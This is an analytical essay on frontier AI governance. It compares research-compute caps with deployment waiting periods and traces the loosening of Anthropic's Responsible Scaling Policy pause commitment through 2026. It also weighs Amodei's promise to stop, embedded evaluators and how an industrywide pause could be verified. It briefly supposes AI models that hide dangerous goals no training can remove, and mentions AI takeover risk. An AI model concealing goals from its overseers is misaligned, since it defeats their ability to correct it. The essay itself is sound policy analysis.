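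Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, the period when AI research speeds itself up dramatically. That is far longer than any delay in the table, but the cap would also take away about three quarters of the example company's research computing, while Amodei's wait would take away none.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason to expect a large effect. When AI helps researchers to produce more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more computing power to test them. Counting that extra computing separately, Tadepalli puts AI's own share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%. The calculation uses a simple equation for progress in software:

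progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Capping research computing at 15% of the total, down from 64%, would roughly halve the pace of progress if labor stayed the same. A two-month wait affects labor instead. If AI did all the research labor and its usefulness doubled every six months, the wait would slow progress by about 12%. If its usefulness doubled every two months, the slowdown would be about 32%. The cap works immediately, while the wait has a larger effect the faster AI improves. A cap set as a percentage also allows more research as the company buys more chips.

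elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, reach a similar conclusion for the AI Futures Project. They rate caps as equally good or slightly better, but would ideally combine the two, and would push for whichever proved much more feasible.

The project disagrees more sharply with Amodei's fifth principle. Lifland prefers a cap over a rule that blocks models that pass a capability threshold without being safe enough. To enforce a threshold, a regulator has to judge how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are good enough, and experts often disagree about both. With a cap, the regulator would instead measure how a company uses its chips.

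That is easier, but not simple. Larsen and Dean would have companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. They count any work that improves capabilities toward the cap, even if it also helps safety, but admit that they have no precise definition of such work. A waiting period needs similar records. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could otherwise break almost any limit on research by using chips that nobody monitors.

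Larsen and Dean do not think a cap would be enough either. They expect that a year's delay would most likely fail to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to adopt a more durable policy.

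## Would Anthropic stop on its own?

Congress has not passed a waiting period or a cap on research computing, so for now a halt at Anthropic would depend on the company's own promises, which have become weaker. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with narrower ones that depend on what its competitors do.

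### The 2023 rule

Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2, which meant it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A level 3 model would make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely or show some ability to act autonomously. Each level had its own safeguards, such as protection against theft of the model's weights.

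Anthropic (2023) made a central promise that applied whatever anyone else did: it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build more capable models faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place. Staff would test for dangerous abilities every three months and each time a model's effective compute (its training compute, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to stop training. It could resume once the safeguards were ready, or if closer analysis showed the test was too cautious. If a model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

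Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." Its one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, Anthropic might loosen the rules substantially after consulting governments.

Anthropic presented all this as an obligation. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement of its policies for the British government, said that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable part. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models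 capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

This rule specified a trigger, a required action and a condition for resuming. But nobody outside Anthropic could enforce it, and the board could rewrite it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are not allowed to own stock in the company directly.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the board did rewrite parts of it. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped automatically requiring stricter safeguards when a model showed early signs that it could replicate itself, and lengthened the time between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In March 2025, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before training models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated the level 3 safeguards, it stopped requiring its security to prevent theft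 by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good, but it was loosening the rules as its models came closer to triggering them.

### What changed in February 2026

Version 3 removed the unconditional pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the most significant update so far. Anthropic now keeps two lists: safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do, and stricter standards it recommends for the whole industry. Under the second list, a company whose AI can automate research should be able to show that even its chief executive could not get around the controls and use a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these standards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

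In a post that accompanied the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more capable models are available by the end.
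- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once models crossed dangerous thresholds. Instead, the US federal government had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organization RAND has described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers, and considers it "currently not possible."

Staff who pushed for the rewrite also argued that the old rule distorted risk assessments. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold could force a pause, employees have a reason to find that it hasn't.

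The third reason is weaker than it looks. The 2023 rule only required Anthropic to pause until it had the necessary safeguards, so it was meant for exactly the case where nobody can build them yet. The rewrite depends on a different argument, which Anthropic makes openly in the new policy: if one company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. That may be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic promised to pause anyway.

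Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, but a promise to pause gives little assurance if the company can withdraw it before it has to pause.

### What the policy requires now

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. Its duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the automated-research threshold that Anthropic says it may soon meet. Crossing the threshold does not by itself require a pause. Anthropic must delay in two situations:

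1. **It is clearly ahead.** Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead."
2. **Its competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. It must then delay as needed until it is at least as careful as they are.

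Neither applies to a close race in which some companies are careless or secretive. This is also the most likely situation, because the leading US companies are so close together and strong evidence about every competitor's safeguards is so hard to get. Anthropic may then continue, but it has to explain in a public risk report why the benefits justify the dangers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, normally make the decision. If the case for continuing depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve.

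Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This is a statement of intent that sets no trigger and requires no action. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained in its log of updates that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, though any company is free to do that.

### The option to pause

On June 4, 2026, a little over three months after the rewrite, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, in which Favaro and Clark wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development." They wanted the world to be able to pause later if it decided to, which is less than the call for an industrywide pause that Fortune (2026) reported.

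They thought a meaningful pause would need several well-funded companies at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions. Each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. The companies would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

The hardest part is checking that companies have really stopped. Satellites can photograph missile silos, which are large, fixed and built for one purpose, but a training run takes place inside a data center that may look the same from outside whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. Cheating would also be very tempting, because a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Favaro and Clark point out that countries have solved similar problems before, as the US and the Soviet Union did in the treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles.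 But the inspections and trust behind such agreements took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations also lists the lack of time as a major obstacle, and calls the history of arms control an inadequate model for AI.

Favaro and Clark wrote that they expect Anthropic "would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other frontier developers verifiably did the same. The systems needed to verify this do not yet exist. Anthropic promised to research them and to organize talks with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies.

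Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but Favaro and Clark argue that this would achieve much less, because it would change which company leads without starting the wider public discussion they want. Some staff feared that a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals recruit and raise money. But a leading company that gave up its lead would show governments much more convincingly than essays can that it believed its own warnings.

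### Amodei's promise to stop

In November 2026, Amodei repeated his case against stopping AI development. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and added, in parentheses, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop."

Amodei's statement makes no exception for what competitors do, so taken literally it goes further than the Responsible Scaling Policy. But he made it in an essay on his own website, and the policy contains no matching rule.

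It is also hard to say what would change his mind. If Anthropic found that its models hid dangerous goals that no known training method could remove, or if one of its models caused a disaster, that would show that current methods had failed. But a developer could still hope that the next method would work. The 2023 rule required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards before it could continue, whereas under Amodei's promise it continues until it no longer believes AI can be made safe. The company's experience with biology suggests that the evidence would be ambiguous for a long time.

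Amodei would be one of the main judges, since the policy gives him and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on most risk assessments. According to Fortune's report on Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, the Trust elects a majority of the board, a company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, and public shareholders have almost no control. Investors therefore could not easily force Amodei to continue, nor could they force him to stop. The most direct check on him is the Trust's power to elect most of the board.

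Favaro and Clark had written that a credible pause must specify its trigger, its end and its judge. Amodei's promise specifies none of them.

### Commercial pressure

Karpf (2026), who has long analyzed the manifestos of technology executives, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei is sincere but thinks his worries come second to his commercial ambitions. In September, before the pretraining delay, Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the AI race and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." He expects Anthropic to revise its safety proposals whenever they get in its way.

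The share offering is only indirect evidence for Karpf's view. The money can buy more chips and new investors will expect growth, but selling shares does not itself make a model more dangerous. The February rewrite is better evidence, because Anthropic dropped a demanding promise before it had to keep it.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. Outsiders cannot easily check how much, because nobody knows what the company would otherwise have earned. Mowshowitz finds the record mixed. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. Even a better record would not show whether Anthropic would accept a long pause, which would cost far more than an ordinary product decision.

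### Evaluators without penalties

Karpf rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. He argues that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and cooperate because they fear large fines, while an evaluator at Anthropic has no such power.

Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's funders paid them as much as its engineers earn, they would depend on the people they were checking. If they earned a fifth as much for similar work, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

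Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and METR's autumn assessment gives some idea of what inside access can achieve. METR estimated a larger speedup than Anthropic's public statement in August had suggested, and an evaluator that only wanted to please the company would be unlikely to publish that. But Anthropic's redactions also showed that the company controls what the public can see.

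The Responsible Scaling Policy provides a little more protection. Once a model crosses the automated-research threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that it significantly redacts for the public. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve them. They can publish their disagreements, but they cannot order Anthropic to stop. Karpf is right about penalties, and Amodei partly concedes this by asking for a law requiring embedded evaluators.

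### A race to the top is still a race

Amodei's main defense of building frontier models at all is the "race to the top." He says this means using competition to spread good practices, not building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

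The 2023 policy is some evidence for this. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require companies to publish theirs.

Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but objects to the wider strategy. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that its rivals copy both races. He thinks this is a bad deal for the world because even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate." He also points out that a company doesn't have to be in first place to set an example, which Amodei accepts. Scientific American noted in June that Anthropic was asking others to be ready to slow down while being one of the fastest-moving companies itself.

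The race to the top may well improve ordinary safety work, but it is unlikely to produce a halt. Companies will copy a filter against misuse if it costs little and attracts recruits, but when one company pauses, a rival gains most by continuing. Anthropic cited this problem when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Its decision gives other companies a reason not to make that promise either.

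### Rules that suit Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who informally advises President Trump, accuses Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda," as Invezz's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026) reports. He warns that this agenda could lead to a ban on open-source models, which other companies can use cheaply. Other critics say that strict rules would keep out new competitors, or that warnings about powerful AI are a form of marketing. The June essay came out as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which added to the suspicion.

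Karpf also thinks Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, but considers them too weak. He says Amodei wants the government to mandate tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Karpf would rather see regulators enforce the law aggressively and hold AI companies liable for harm.

The law Amodei proposes would apply to Anthropic too, and leave it open to lawsuits and stricter state rules. The Responsible Scaling Policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork.

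The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. A testing requirement adds little work for Anthropic if it already does the tests, and may burden a newcomer. A 60-to-90-day waiting period would most affect the companies with the best models, including Anthropic, which so far waits only 14 days. That would be an odd rule to ask for if Anthropic only wanted to hold back smaller rivals.

### How far the six-week delay answers the doubts

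The six-week pretraining delay is the best evidence that Anthropic will give something up. Rivals are only a few months behind, so six weeks matter. Amodei, who presented the delay as voluntary, announced it about five weeks after the company filed to go public, when bad news about its next model could have put off investors. The delay therefore counts against the view that Anthropic's warnings are only marketing.

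The delay is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would stop. It was short and left most research running, which is why its modeled effect is only a few days. Anthropic chose the length and can end the delay without asking the embedded evaluators or anyone else outside the company. A real halt could last a year or more while a competitor took the lead, and Anthropic has not yet done anything comparable.

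January will be a better test, because Amodei will then have to decide whether to extend the delay. An extension would hurt Anthropic more than the original six weeks, which it has presumably planned for. If pretraining starts on time, outsiders will need an account of what the safety teams achieved, preferably by the evaluators, to know whether Amodei had good reason to go ahead.
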